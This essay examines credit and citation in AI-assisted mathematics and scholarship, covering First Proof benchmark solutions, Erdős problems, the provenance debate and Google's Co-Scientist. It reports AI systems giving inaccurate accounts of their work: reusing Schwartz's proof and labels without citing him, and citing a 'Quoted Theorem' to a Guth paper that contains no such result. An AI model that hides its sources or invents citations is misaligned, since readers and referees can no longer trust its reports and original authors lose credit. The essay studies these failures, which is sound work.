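| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 17 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Failed | 22 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 10 |

The last column includes a failed solution to Problem 4 that contains a made-up theorem, so at least 24 solutions have citation problems.

The pattern probably arises because a system most needs a citation when it can't prove a step. It may then cite a paper for the step, and the proof fails if the paper doesn't contain it. A system that can prove every step doesn't need citations to complete the proof, even if it learned the whole proof from someone else's paper. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro may have encouraged this, because it called for "either complete proofs or careful citations" for intermediate statements, although it also called for the usual standards of mathematical scholarship, which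 include giving credit. Referees may also have listed fewer omissions in proofs they were rejecting anyway.

### Schwartz's argument without Schwartz's name

The clearest omissions were in Problem 2, which Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed. It grew out of a question about paper Möbius bands, made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining the ends. This is possible only if the strip is long enough for its width, and in 1977 Halpern and Weaver conjectured that the length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times the width. Schwartz proved the conjecture in a paper published in 2025, after working on the question on and off for about four years.

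For First Proof, he replaced the smooth paper with a strip of flat triangles that change shape slightly when the strip becomes a band. Each triangle's edge along the strip's border gets shorter, and its other two edges get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to paper that doesn't stretch or shrink. A system would have to find its own proof, or recognize that his proof was relevant and adapt it to the new setting.

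The main step in that argument is to find two straight lines across the strip that lie in the same plane and at right angles in the finished band, like the bars of a T. Comparing distances on the flat strip with those in the T then shows that the strip must be longer than √3 times its width. The other half of the solution is to construct bands with length-to-width ratios as close to √3 as one likes.

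Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places. It kept his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The UCLA harness's solution changed the argument a little more but used the same labels. It cited older papers on Möbius bands by Sadowsky and Wunderlich but not Schwartz's. One referee, evidently Schwartz, called this "pretty shocking".

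ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but only as background for the construction in the second half of its solution. The first half follows his argument closely without crediting him for it. Anyone who checked the reference would find a real, relevant paper but would not learn what the solution had taken from it. Momus was the only system to rely on Schwartz's theorem openly, and the referees rejected its solution because the theorem does not apply to the distorted triangles.

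The other three solutions passed with minor revisions, although Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted work like this would have faced a charge of plagiarism. ProofCouncil's solution was partly original. Its second half contained a construction from six triangles that surprised and impressed the referees. A reader who didn't know Schwartz's paper could not have told which half was original.

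The evidence that Schwartz's paper influenced these solutions is unusually strong. A proof works equally well with any letters, so a system is very unlikely to pick the labels B, T, D and H by chance. Schwartz also estimated that a good graduate student who knew his earlier solution could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. All three solutions came mainly from GPT-5.5 Pro, though, so they are not independent cases. The labels also don't show how the paper reached the systems. The model may have learned the argument in training, or a harness may have downloaded the paper, which the test setup allowed.

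The referees could hardly have missed this omission, because the person who set the problem had written the uncited paper. They would be much less likely to notice the uncited use of an obscure paper like Smith's, so the count of missing citations is probably too low.

### What the referees could infer about Turetsky

The referees had less evidence to judge from in Problem 1. The problem is to determine whether an infinite mathematical structure can exist in which every symmetry has an effective description in terms of some finite set of elements, but no single finite set works for all the symmetries. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both proved that such a structure exists. Their arguments were similar to ones in papers by the logician Turetsky, which neither solution cited.

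Referees thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems had known of his work, especially because keywords in the problem also appear in the title of his paper "Coding in the Automorphism Group of a Computably Categorical Structure". But the people who wrote the problem chose those keywords, so the overlap shows that a search could easily have found the paper, not that either system found or remembered it. The two solutions resemble each other, but both again came from GPT-5.5 Pro, and Abouzaid and colleagues don't mention any copied labels or phrasing like those in Problem 2.

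The problem's contributors took several days to find their own solution, which is based on the additive group of the rational numbers, but one referee thought an expert who knew Turetsky's work and a related paper well enough could have solved the problem in a few hours. Knowing that literature would therefore have been a real help, though GPT-5.5 Pro might have solved the problem without it.

The referees were right to ask for the citations whether or not the system drew on Turetsky's work, because he published a similar argument first. Their stronger criticism, that leaving him out was a "serious and very concerning oversight", depends on influence, and they made it conditional on the system having known his work.

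Better records could settle part of this question. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes Ansatz, a harness that stores each accepted claim with the claims its proof depends on. When Ansatz recalls a result from an earlier project, it also records which project the result came from. Such records can trace an idea through the system's own work, but not back to a paper in the underlying model's training data.

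### Citing a theorem that isn't there

No system solved Problem 4, which Larry Guth of MIT contributed. The problem was to prove certain inequalities about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted solution relies on a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially the statement it was supposed to prove. The attempt attributes this theorem to Proposition 9.1 of Guth's paper "Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles". The paper is real, but it contains no such result.

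The cited work exists, so a program that checks for fabricated references would accept the citation. The solution even credits the right person, because Guth proved the statement as a postdoc in a paper he never published. The model probably didn't know about that proof. Guth is a likely name to cite in this field, just as well-known researchers are likely names in invented references.

Other failed solutions had bad citations at their hardest steps. In Problem 3, which is about the probability that a weighted sum of random events reaches its average, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each attributed two key lemmas to papers that do not appear to contain them. One of the UCLA harness's lemmas is false, and even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's would settle a form of an open conjecture. In Problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written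 before anyone had defined the concept in the generality it needed. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error that Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have trouble spotting.

Overlooking earlier work can also lead to a weaker result. ProofCouncil's partial solution to Problem 3 was correct and contained new results. Its main tool was in effect a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which mathematicians have studied for almost 40 years, but the system didn't identify the connection. If it had, it could have found a theorem by Pokrovskiy that proves the inequality for every probability up to 10⁻⁴⁶, as the human authors did.

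### Scoring attribution separately

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tests five systems on ten new problems. In October 2026, about 30 referees scored each solution separately for correctness, exposition and attribution, without knowing which system had written it. First Proof's press release (2026) defines attribution as whether a solution credits the existing work it relies on. Each solution's scores were averaged across referees and could be negative.

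A referee reading an anonymous solution can't see what the system relied on, so the score must depend largely on which earlier works the referee recognizes in the argument. Although "relies on" suggests influence, the score therefore probably measures something closer to priority. The referees also went by priority when they asked for citations to Turetsky.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had adequate citations in four of its ten solutions. ProofCouncil, which now uses Astra along with other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had them in seven of ten. Counting solutions with minor errors as correct, Astra solved seven of the problems and ProofCouncil solved nine. So at least three of Astra's correct solutions and at least two of ProofCouncil's lacked adequate citations.

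First Proof reports that frontier models cite the literature much better than before. This is consistent with the earlier results. In the second batch, referees found citation problems in six of ProofCouncil's nine solutions and nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten, counting the invented theorem. But the math problems and the scoring had changed by October, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The choice of problems could strongly affect attribution scores. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's only solution without a citation issue was to Problem 7, which is about a newly defined mathematical object. The referees flagged no citation issues in the other systems' solutions to that problem either. A system has less chance to leave out an important source when a problem has no close predecessors. With only ten problems per batch, a few like this could noticeably raise the scores.

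ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. The comparison shows that better citations are possible with current models, but not which part of the harness produced them. Jiang and colleagues note in their survey that the systems differed in their models and tools as well as in how they organized the work.

### Old solutions to open problems

Language models can also restore credit by finding papers that specialists have overlooked. The First Proof organizers dropped one candidate problem from the second batch after a language model's search found a published result from which the answer followed quickly. The problem's contributor evidently hadn't known of that result.

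The problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database, include many more examples. The database labels a problem "open" when its maintainers don't know of a solution, so a published one may still exist. Bubeck and colleagues report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the database did not mark as solved. They credit its ability to search for concepts instead of particular words, which helps when a solution uses another field's terminology. A search like this might also find Smith's article, at least if its full text were available.

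In a larger search, which Jiang and colleagues summarize in their survey, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI to screen 700 conjectures labeled "open", and human experts then evaluated the results. Thirteen of the conjectures turned out to have solutions. The AI produced five that seemed to be new, but the other eight were already in the literature, so most of the apparent progress was in finding other people's work.

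A model that draws on a published argument is useful if it names the paper, but it might instead present the argument as new. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". It resembles cryptomnesia, except that a person who has forgotten a source once knew it, while a model may never have learned to connect the argument with its author. In both cases, nothing in the output shows that a source exists, so experts have to find it themselves. This is why Feng and colleagues could say only that the five solutions seemed new.

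A community wiki on AI work on the Erdős problems gives a rough idea of how often people find earlier work after AI produces a result. By the survey's count, the data up to June 30, 2026 list 57 problems with an AI result, little human involvement and no known comparable literature. For another 24 problems, someone identified comparable literature only after the AI result. Those 24 make up about 30 percent of the two groups together, ignoring any overlap. This share does not measure how often AI copies proofs, because "comparable" literature may contain a different argument and some of the listed results are partial or wrong. The share could also rise if someone finds older papers on problems in the first group.

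### Problem 728

A proof may be built largely from known ideas even if nobody finds an earlier solution. Problem 728 is regarded as the first Erdős problem that an AI system fully solved by itself. Kevin Barreto ran the system, which combined GPT-5.2 Pro with Harmonic's program Aristotle and produced a final proof in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates that proof into ordinary mathematics and compares it with earlier work.

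The problem is to find how large k = a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × k!, where a factorial such as 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. For example, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 give k = 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. Some choices of a and b make the problem trivial, so both must be well below n for large n. Under this condition, the AI proof shows that k can be close to any fixed multiple of log n for infinitely many n.

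The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The question is then whether C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. In the example, m = 3 and k = 2, and C(5, 2) = 10 divides C(6, 3) = 20.

The proof finds larger examples by working with one prime p at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. In base 2, 3 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 110 involves two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 twice. The proof then shows that some m produce enough carries for all the relevant primes at once, while none of the k numbers after m is divisible by an unusually high power of any of those primes.

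Much of this was already in the literature. Erdős had set a related problem in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik*. Its published solutions show that for almost all m, the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides C(2m, m) if k is a sufficiently small multiple of log m. That product equals k! × C(m + k, k), so C(m + k, k) also divides C(2m, m). This proves the divisibility in Problem 728 for small multiples of log m, and the AI proof extends it to all multiples.

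Carl Pomerance had also used Kummer's theorem to show that, for any fixed k, m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. His proof also uses the fact that the digits of m behave much like random digits. The AI's argument, which Sothanaphan describes as "in the same vein", lets k grow with m and handles a more complicated divisor. Forum participants searched the literature and found no earlier solution to the full problem.

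In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite a distinction by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one extreme, a model reproduces a solution it saw in training. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in a way that can count as real research. Problem 728 appears to be closer to the second, though they warn that it can be hard to tell where a solution belongs. Their benchmark, in which AI systems attempt 68 open problems, controls for the cost of the attempts and for human help, but not for how much of a solution was already known.

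The Lean checker didn't require any mention of Erdős or Pomerance. The written account credits them because people searched the literature for it. After Sothanaphan finished an early version, Pomerance extended his earlier work and obtained similar results.

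## Whether an untraceable source is owed credit

Pomerance appears in the written account of Problem 728 because people looked for earlier work and found his. If nobody finds Smith's article, the scholar can't cite it. Earp and colleagues argue that this may still wrong Smith, even though everyone acted in good faith. Two blog posts reply to the two-page version of their argument, "LLM use in scholarly writing poses a provenance problem", published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. 4gravitons argues that academic citation has never tracked provenance, and Berry (2025), in *Provenance Anxiety*, that complete attribution was always impossible.

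### Why leaving Smith out might wrong her

The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Scholars owe credit to people whose distinctive ideas shape their work.
2. A text in a model's training data can shape what a scholar writes, even if the scholar has never heard of it.
3. The scholar then benefits from the ideas, while the person who had them gets no recognition.
4. That person has therefore suffered a wrong, even if nobody is to blame.

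Plagiarizing Smith's argument doesn't take it away from her, as theft would. Earp and colleagues think the wrong is mainly that others use her ideas without recognizing them as hers. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who describes how people can be wronged as knowers. Fricker's classic cases involve prejudice, which Earp and colleagues think would make the wrong to Smith worse but isn't necessary for it.

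There is also a practical case for the first step. Researchers publish their results for anyone to use, and recognition is most of what they get in return. If people could use a result without naming its author, researchers would have less reason to publish.

The last step is easier to dispute, because people can lose out without being wronged, as when an applicant loses a job to a slightly better candidate. Wronging someone normally means failing in a duty, and the scholar can hardly have a duty to cite a paper they had no way of finding. Earp and colleagues see the difficulty and call the case "a perpetratorless crime".

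One way to defend their conclusion is to separate debt from blame. If a bank mistakenly pays a stranger's money into a customer's account, the customer has done nothing wrong but must return the money on finding out. Similarly, the scholar may be blameless for leaving Smith out but still have to add the citation on learning of her article. This claim is weaker than saying that the scholar wronged Smith, but it is enough to explain why she is owed something.

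### Unearned credit and denied credit

Earp and colleagues find two wrongs in ordinary cryptomnesia. One person gets unearned credit for an idea, and the person who originated it is denied credit. Both can also happen when the idea comes from a model. Disclosing the use of AI helps with the unearned credit, but it doesn't give the originator any.

Suppose the scholar publishes every prompt, the model's unedited paragraph and a record of their own changes. Readers can then see that the scholar supplied only fragments of the argument, so the scholar gets no unearned credit for the rest. But Smith still gets no credit, because neither the scholar nor the model mentioned her in these records. Earp and colleagues also suggest a shorter statement, warning that the model's training data may have included similar published work. Readers would learn from it that someone like Smith might exist, but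 not who she is.

Full disclosure is also difficult in practice. A day's work can involve hundreds of prompts, and the chats may contain private information. Scholars may write less freely if they know others will read every attempt. Publishing only the final prompts would hide much of the scholar's own work, which often consists of refining prompts.

Berry asks why scholars should have to declare language models when they don't declare spell-checkers or search engines. He proposes a note for tools that contribute more than 30 percent and a declaration for those above 60 percent, but he doesn't explain how to measure the percentages. He also overlooks an important difference between the tools. A search engine affects what a scholar reads, but its results lead to pages whose authors the scholar can name, whereas ChatGPT's paragraph didn't point to any source.

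*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) asks whether it might be enough to cite the AI model itself. That would also disclose the use of AI, but it would credit a commercial product with Smith's argument. The paper also notes that many academics consider undisclosed AI writing comparable to plagiarism, which has led some researchers to hide their use of AI even more. Readers therefore can't count on disclosure even to keep researchers from getting credit they didn't earn.

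### Smith, Jones and the Bible

The argument depends on Smith's article having shaped the paragraph, but the model might have written the same thing without it. The better-known "Jones (2005)" is more likely to have changed what the model wrote, so Earp and colleagues consider the wrong to Jones more direct. The argument is therefore weaker for Smith, even though Smith needs it more, because a referee would probably recognize Jones's work anyway.

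Influence alone doesn't create a duty to give credit. An essay that recommends turning the other cheek doesn't need to cite the Gospel of Matthew, despite the Bible's great influence. Earp and colleagues account for this by limiting the duty to distinctive ideas, and *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* similarly exempts common knowledge.

But most common knowledge was once somebody's distinctive idea. Physicists who use general relativity rarely cite Einstein's 1915 work. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", in which a field absorbs an idea so thoroughly that people stop citing its source. Einstein loses citations but still gets credit, because physicists know the theory is his. Leaving out a name therefore seems harmless when informed readers can supply it, as they can for Einstein and the Bible, and perhaps for Jones, but not for Smith.

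Language models could make an idea common before its author is known. If thousands of scholars get Smith's argument from ChatGPT, it may soon look like common knowledge that needs no citation. Unlike Einstein's readers, who learned his name before they stopped citing him, these scholars would never have learned Smith's name.

### Having the same idea independently

People have always had ideas that someone else had already published. Merton (1963) writes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science records thousands of such cases, some nearly simultaneous and others years apart. In a 1961 passage quoted by *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had gone further and proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery that only one person made is the exception that needs explaining. Many of Henry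 Cavendish's discoveries, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

Merton's hypothesis is hard to test, because nobody can observe who would have made a discovery if its discoverer hadn't. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for indirect evidence in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference in later citations as multiple discoveries. The results support Merton's view that discoveries depend more on their historical context than on individual genius, though they don't fit the statistical model he used. But two papers can displace the same reference without containing the same idea, so this is weaker evidence than comparing the papers themselves would provide.

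If independent discovery is common, the essay's resemblance to Smith's article is poor evidence that the article influenced it. Shared details that serve no purpose, such as the labels that AI systems kept from Schwartz's Möbius-band proof, are much better evidence. Earp and colleagues correctly point out that a model trained on Smith's article, unlike a scientist who has never seen it, is not independent of it. But this shows only that the article could have influenced the paragraph.

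Scientists seem to have become more relaxed about others independently making the same discovery. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 such cases. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92 percent led to strenuous disputes over who was first, compared with 33 percent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton suggests that scientists had come to expect others to be working on the same problems.

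He also argues that repeated discovery can be useful. A published idea may go unnoticed until someone else has it, so each repetition improves its chances of being taken up. Smith's argument might reach more people through the scholar's essay than it did in 1975. Her field could benefit even though she doesn't. But readers who don't know about her article won't find García's objection to it.

### Forgetting a source and never having known it

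Cryptomnesia makes it hard even for honest people to know whether an idea is their own. Merton gives the example of the statistician W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a 1956 textbook with Harry Roberts. They numbered each table by the page it appeared on, which made tables easy to find. An economist later wrote that a 1932 handbook by Dunlap and Kurtz had used the same system. Wallis replied that he was almost certain he had the handbook in his office, among books his predecessor had left him. He didn't remember opening it, but he thought he might have seen the numbering there, forgotten it and later thought of it "fresh".

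People can even forget their own ideas. Otto Loewi, a Nobel laureate, woke one night with the idea for an experiment that proved that nerve impulses are transmitted chemically. Years later, a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea 18 years before that night.

Wallis could at least look for the source on his shelves, but the scholar who used ChatGPT never had Smith's article and so has nothing to remember. Earp and colleagues call this "AI-mediated cryptomnesia", though nobody involved has forgotten anything in the ordinary sense. The closest human case is their example of a forgetful senior colleague who passes on Smith's idea in conversation. The scholar could thank the colleague in the acknowledgements, which would be honest but would give Smith no credit.

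If Smith is wronged when the idea comes through ChatGPT, she is also wronged when it comes through the colleague. This must have happened to many authors, and academics have mostly put up with it. Berry takes this as a reason to doubt that there is a new ethical problem. He argues that scholars have always assembled their ideas from half-remembered reading, classes and conversations, and that a bibliography of everything that contributed to an article would be longer than the article. He thinks the provenance problem would vanish if people accepted this.

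Berry is right that nobody can credit everything, but some people may still be owed credit, just as someone who can't return every kindness can still be obliged to return some. His claim that a model's text doesn't contain Smith's ideas "in any recoverable form" is too strong as a general claim, because experts have matched AI-written proposals and proofs to their sources step by step. His argument works better against demanding a complete history of every idea than against asking for a citation to one article that makes the same argument.

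### Crediting whoever published first

4gravitons describes the strongest alternative to the argument from influence, which is that authors should credit whoever published an idea first, however it reached them. Under this rule, if Smith published the argument first, the scholar should cite her, even if ChatGPT never trained on her article or would have written the same paragraph without it. To decide whether she is owed credit, readers only need to compare the two texts and their dates, not examine the model. The same rule applies to people who don't use a model.

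This rule also explains why an author who has an idea independently is expected to cite an earlier paper on it, even if they learn of the paper only afterward. If credit were owed only for influence, they would have no reason to cite it.

The rule works less well for Pauli. According to *On Pauli’s invention of non-Abelian Kaluza-Klein Theory in 1953*, he had worked out his theory in considerable detail by the summer of 1953. The theory, which he described in letters to the physicist Abraham Pais and in two seminars in Zürich that November, contained all the important formulas that Yang and Mills later published. He did not formally publish it because he saw no way to give mass to its force-carrying particles, so priority went to Yang and Mills, although Yang seems to have read one of his letters.

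Requiring publication makes sense because anyone can check and build on a published paper, and the rule encourages people to make their work available. But credit can't depend only on who published first. If a referee took an idea from a manuscript under review and published it before the author did, nearly everyone would call it plagiarism, because the idea came from the manuscript. For the same reason, if Yang learned something important from Pauli's letter, he owed Pauli an acknowledgement.

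The two rules give different answers in several of these cases:

| Case | Is credit owed for influence? | Is credit owed for priority? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smith published first, and her article shaped the paragraph | Yes | Yes |
| Smith published first, but the match is a coincidence | No | Yes |
| Jones shaped the paragraph, but someone else published the idea first | Yes | No |
| Yang learned from Pauli's unpublished letter | Yes | No |
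| The referee took an idea from a manuscript | Yes | No |

It seems most reasonable that scholars should credit a source if they know either that it shaped their work or that the idea was published there first. For ideas that come from a model's training, though, scholars can usually check only who published first.

The priority rule doesn't fully resolve the original worry, because it requires the scholar to cite Smith but doesn't help them find her. It also gives no credit to authors like Jones, whose influence may have been greater. 4gravitons concedes that funders who want to support the people with the most influential ideas would need to track where ideas come from, and that citations are a poor way to do this. One commenter under the post quotes Leibniz, who wanted people to know the true origins of inventions partly so that others could learn how discoveries are made, which they can't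 learn from a list of who published first.

Not all academics follow the rule either. Another commenter prefers to cite review articles over primary sources, because citations are mainly meant to help readers understand the subject. This commenter would cite Brown's review and might leave out Smith, though readers could still find her in the review.

### How hard the scholar should look

Earp and colleagues suggest that scholars treat AI text as a draft that needs an ordinary literature review, with help from plagiarism checkers and academic search tools. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* similarly argues that before presenting a model's answer as their own, people should check carefully whether the result or a close variant has already been published.

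Scholars have a duty to search for the sources of their ideas whether or not they use AI, but using a model gives them an extra reason to search. The model was trained on far more text than a scholar could read, so a paragraph it writes may follow a source the scholar would never have come across. It has probably also saved the scholar time that they could spend searching. How much they should search depends on what the essay claims. A familiar point in the introduction needs little checking, while an argument that the scholar presents as the essay's main contribution needs a great deal.

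Asking the same model whether the idea is new is not enough. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* describes how a model can report that it searched and found nothing, without claiming the idea as its own discovery, and the user can then announce that the idea is new. Neither has lied, but the claim of originality rests only on a failed search.

Berry sees an infinite regress in using AI to check AI. This would be a problem if the scholar had to trust the checker. But if the checker finds Smith's article, the scholar can read it and judge for themselves. The greater danger is that it finds nothing. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), which studied papers from three language-processing conferences, found that citations generated by models favor older and highly cited work. Smith's article is old, but its obscurity would make models less likely to cite it. The models also produced too few citations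 that criticize or contrast with the cited work, so relying on them could make scholars engage less critically with earlier research.

Radu and Rocher demand that researchers credit every idea to its original author, which, taken literally, is more than anyone can guarantee. A fairer standard would be to search thoroughly, claim no more originality than the search supports, and correct the record if someone later points out a source.

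### What developers owe

Scholars have limited ability to trace sources, because the companies that make the models control the training data. Earp and colleagues ask whether developers have a duty to improve attribution, but say little about what it would involve. The case for such a duty is fairly strong, because developers benefit commercially from other people's writing and only they can search the training data of most commercial models.

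*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* argues that whenever someone credits an AI system with a discovery, the training data, training code and model should be public, along with a full record of the prompts and responses. It cites IBM's Granite models as an example of the necessary openness about data and training. Searchable data would let the scholar check whether Smith's article was included. But the paper acknowledges that an idea may appear in other words or another language, which would make it hard to find. Even a successful search would show only that the model could have learned from Smith.

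The paper also suggests keeping scientific work out of commercial models until they can attribute it reliably, or delaying the public release of new papers so that companies can't train on them immediately. Neither would do much for Smith, whose article is already in the training data. Delays would also keep new work from human readers. A model that had never trained on the scientific literature might be worse at recognizing that an essay repeats an old argument. Keeping papers out could therefore prevent some uncredited borrowing but make the rest harder to detect.

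A more modest duty would be to build tools that look for an idea's origin as well as a page that supports it. This would help with credit, which Silvello considers largely neglected. If tools only made citations easier to verify, Brown could still get all of Smith's credit.

Sometimes there may be no single source to find. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* asks whether ordinary citation can cope with "hundreds or thousands" of hidden contributors. If each had a tiny effect on a paragraph, a list of them all would be almost useless. If Smith had the idea first, that would be a reason to single her out, but her influence would not be. Earp and colleagues end by wondering whether scholarship should depend less on individual credit. Berry is sympathetic but acknowledges that academic hiring, peer review and research assessment all rely on identifiable authors. As long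 as they do, Smith will lose something by being left out.

### Whether anyone is left to blame

The scholar may search carefully, with good tools from the developer, and still not find Smith's article. Earp and colleagues call this a "responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias's term for harm with no obvious agent to blame. If the idea had come from the forgetful colleague, the scholar could partly blame him for presenting it as his own. A language model can't take a share of the blame because it is not a moral agent, and it would be absurd to punish it or expect a meaningful apology from it. Earp and colleagues conclude that this part of the blame seems to disappear.

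The contrast with the colleague is weaker than it looks. He honestly forgot where he had read the idea, so he may not deserve much blame either. People also chose the model's training data, decided how much source information to keep and offered the model as a writing assistant. If a developer could have helped scholars find Smith at reasonable cost and chose not to, it deserves some of the blame.

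In the remaining cases, no reasonable effort would have prevented the omission. Such omissions are not new, since a careful author in 1980 could easily have missed an article in a journal that no index covered, and nobody would have been at fault. Language models may make them far more common, which is a reason to expect more of the people who build and use these models.

Smith is still owed the citation if someone finds her article later. The scholar should then ask the journal to add it, and anyone who has taken the argument from the essay should cite her too. She would then get credit from that point on, but this couldn't make up for any job or grant that earlier recognition might have helped her get.

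## What missing credit means for research integrity and oversight

Whether leaving Smith out counts as misconduct depends mostly on what the scholar knew. Under the US rule for research supported by the Public Health Service, using another person's ideas without credit is plagiarism. But an institution can find misconduct only if the scholar acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the rule excludes honest error.

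The scholar had never heard of Smith, so they didn't take her argument knowingly. Recklessness is harder to rule out, because the rule defines it as indifference to a known risk. Someone arguably fits that definition if they know that language models can repeat other people's ideas but present a model's argument as new without looking for earlier versions.

### Which failures the rules can catch

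The same rule defines fabrication as making up data or results, which doesn't obviously include making up a reference. Publication venues are more explicit. Since 2023, the preprint server arXiv has held authors responsible for everything in their papers, including incorrect references that an AI tool wrote. The ICLR 2026 conference required authors to disclose their use of language models and could reject without review any paper that broke its rules.

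These rules are easiest to enforce when the paper itself contains the evidence, such as a suspicious reference that an editor can look up. When a reference is missing, the editor has no citation to check.

| Failure | Plagiarism rule | Responsibility for references | AI statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cited work doesn't exist | Doesn't clearly apply | A search can reveal it | No help |
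| The cited work doesn't support the claim | Doesn't apply | Someone has to read the source | No help |
| The author read Smith's article and left it out | Applies | No reference to check | No help |
| A model supplied Smith's argument to an author who had never heard of her | Applies only if the author was reckless | No reference to check | Can show which ideas came from the model |

An AI statement helps only in the last row, and only if authors write one and make it specific. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened all the new arXiv papers in classical analysis and representation theory from September 14 to 18, 2026. Of the 152 papers, 85 had no AI statement, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported using it only for things like language or figures, and 6 stated that the authors had used none.

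Because 85 papers don't state whether they used AI, the share that used it for the mathematics could be anywhere from 35 percent, if none of the 85 did, to 91 percent, if all of them did. De Bie thinks the true figure is probably above the reported one. The count covers one week and two fields, so it may not represent mathematics as a whole.

De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, asking them to add a statement or commenting on the one they had. In the 33 replies so far, several authors promised to add one in the next revision, but some refused to name the model they had used. Springer has told the editorial board of a journal De Bie serves that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. This would make a missing statement easier to interpret, though editors would still have no simple way to check a claim that no AI was used.

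De Bie recommends that authors state which model they used, which section, theorem or lemma it worked on, and whether it explored, proved or reviewed. This would help a referee look for the source of an idea, although it doesn't identify the source. If the authors write that a model proved Lemma 3, the referee can start by searching for earlier proofs of it. A general statement that the authors used AI gives the referee no starting point.

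### What readers and reviewers lose

Readers who don't know that the argument is Smith's will miss García's objection, Müller's repair, and any later correction. If a journal retracted Smith's article because of an error, a database could flag every paper that cites it, but it would not flag the scholar's essay.

Missing credit can also make an argument look better supported than it is. Suppose ten scholars get Smith's argument from the same model and publish it. A reader may think they each reached it independently, when all ten may depend on one article from 1975. If the essays cited Smith, the reader would know to count them as one line of reasoning.

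If the author doesn't search for earlier work, reviewers have to. The experts who looked for the sources of AI-generated proposals often spent more than an hour on each. If three reviewers each search for an hour, they spend three hours replacing one hour of the author's time, and another three are needed if the author resubmits the paper elsewhere. The reviewers also have less information than the author, because they haven't seen the prompts and may not know which parts a model wrote.

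Companies that build research systems expect this burden to grow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validating "the coming wave of AI-generated ideas" as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and calls for new ways to keep peer review working.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* warns that, in the longer term, people who stop getting credit for what they know may publish less, leaving both readers and future models with less new material to learn from. This effect may be weaker among academics, who need publications to get hired, than among the bloggers and journalists the framework also covers.

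### What Google's co-scientist had to work with

People who fund, use or regulate AI research systems often rely on claims of discovery to judge what the systems can do. These claims are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the answer was already available to the system. One of the best-known claims involves Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents built on the Gemini language model propose, criticize and rank hypotheses.

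The test concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, or head, that contains its DNA, and a tail that attaches to bacteria and determines which ones it can infect. Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs) are pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria in similar particles and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They build their own capsids but not tails.

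José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs had come to exist in so many bacterial species. According to Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, they chose a question that their own recent, unpublished experiments had addressed. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's result that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria.

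*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reached this hypothesis "independently" in two days, with "only minimal background information". But that information included a paper by Penadés's own team, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), which, as its title indicates, had reported much of what the answer required.

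According to the paper's abstract, cf-PICIs make their own capsids, need only tails from phages, and occur in both gram-positive and gram-negative bacteria, two very different groups. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a natural next guess is that cf-PICIs reach new species by using different tails.

The team had assumed that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but their unpublished result showed that cf-PICI capsids could also join tails outside it. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* reports that some cf-PICIs can use tails from different phage species. Penadés has said that everything the AI system needed had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system put them together.

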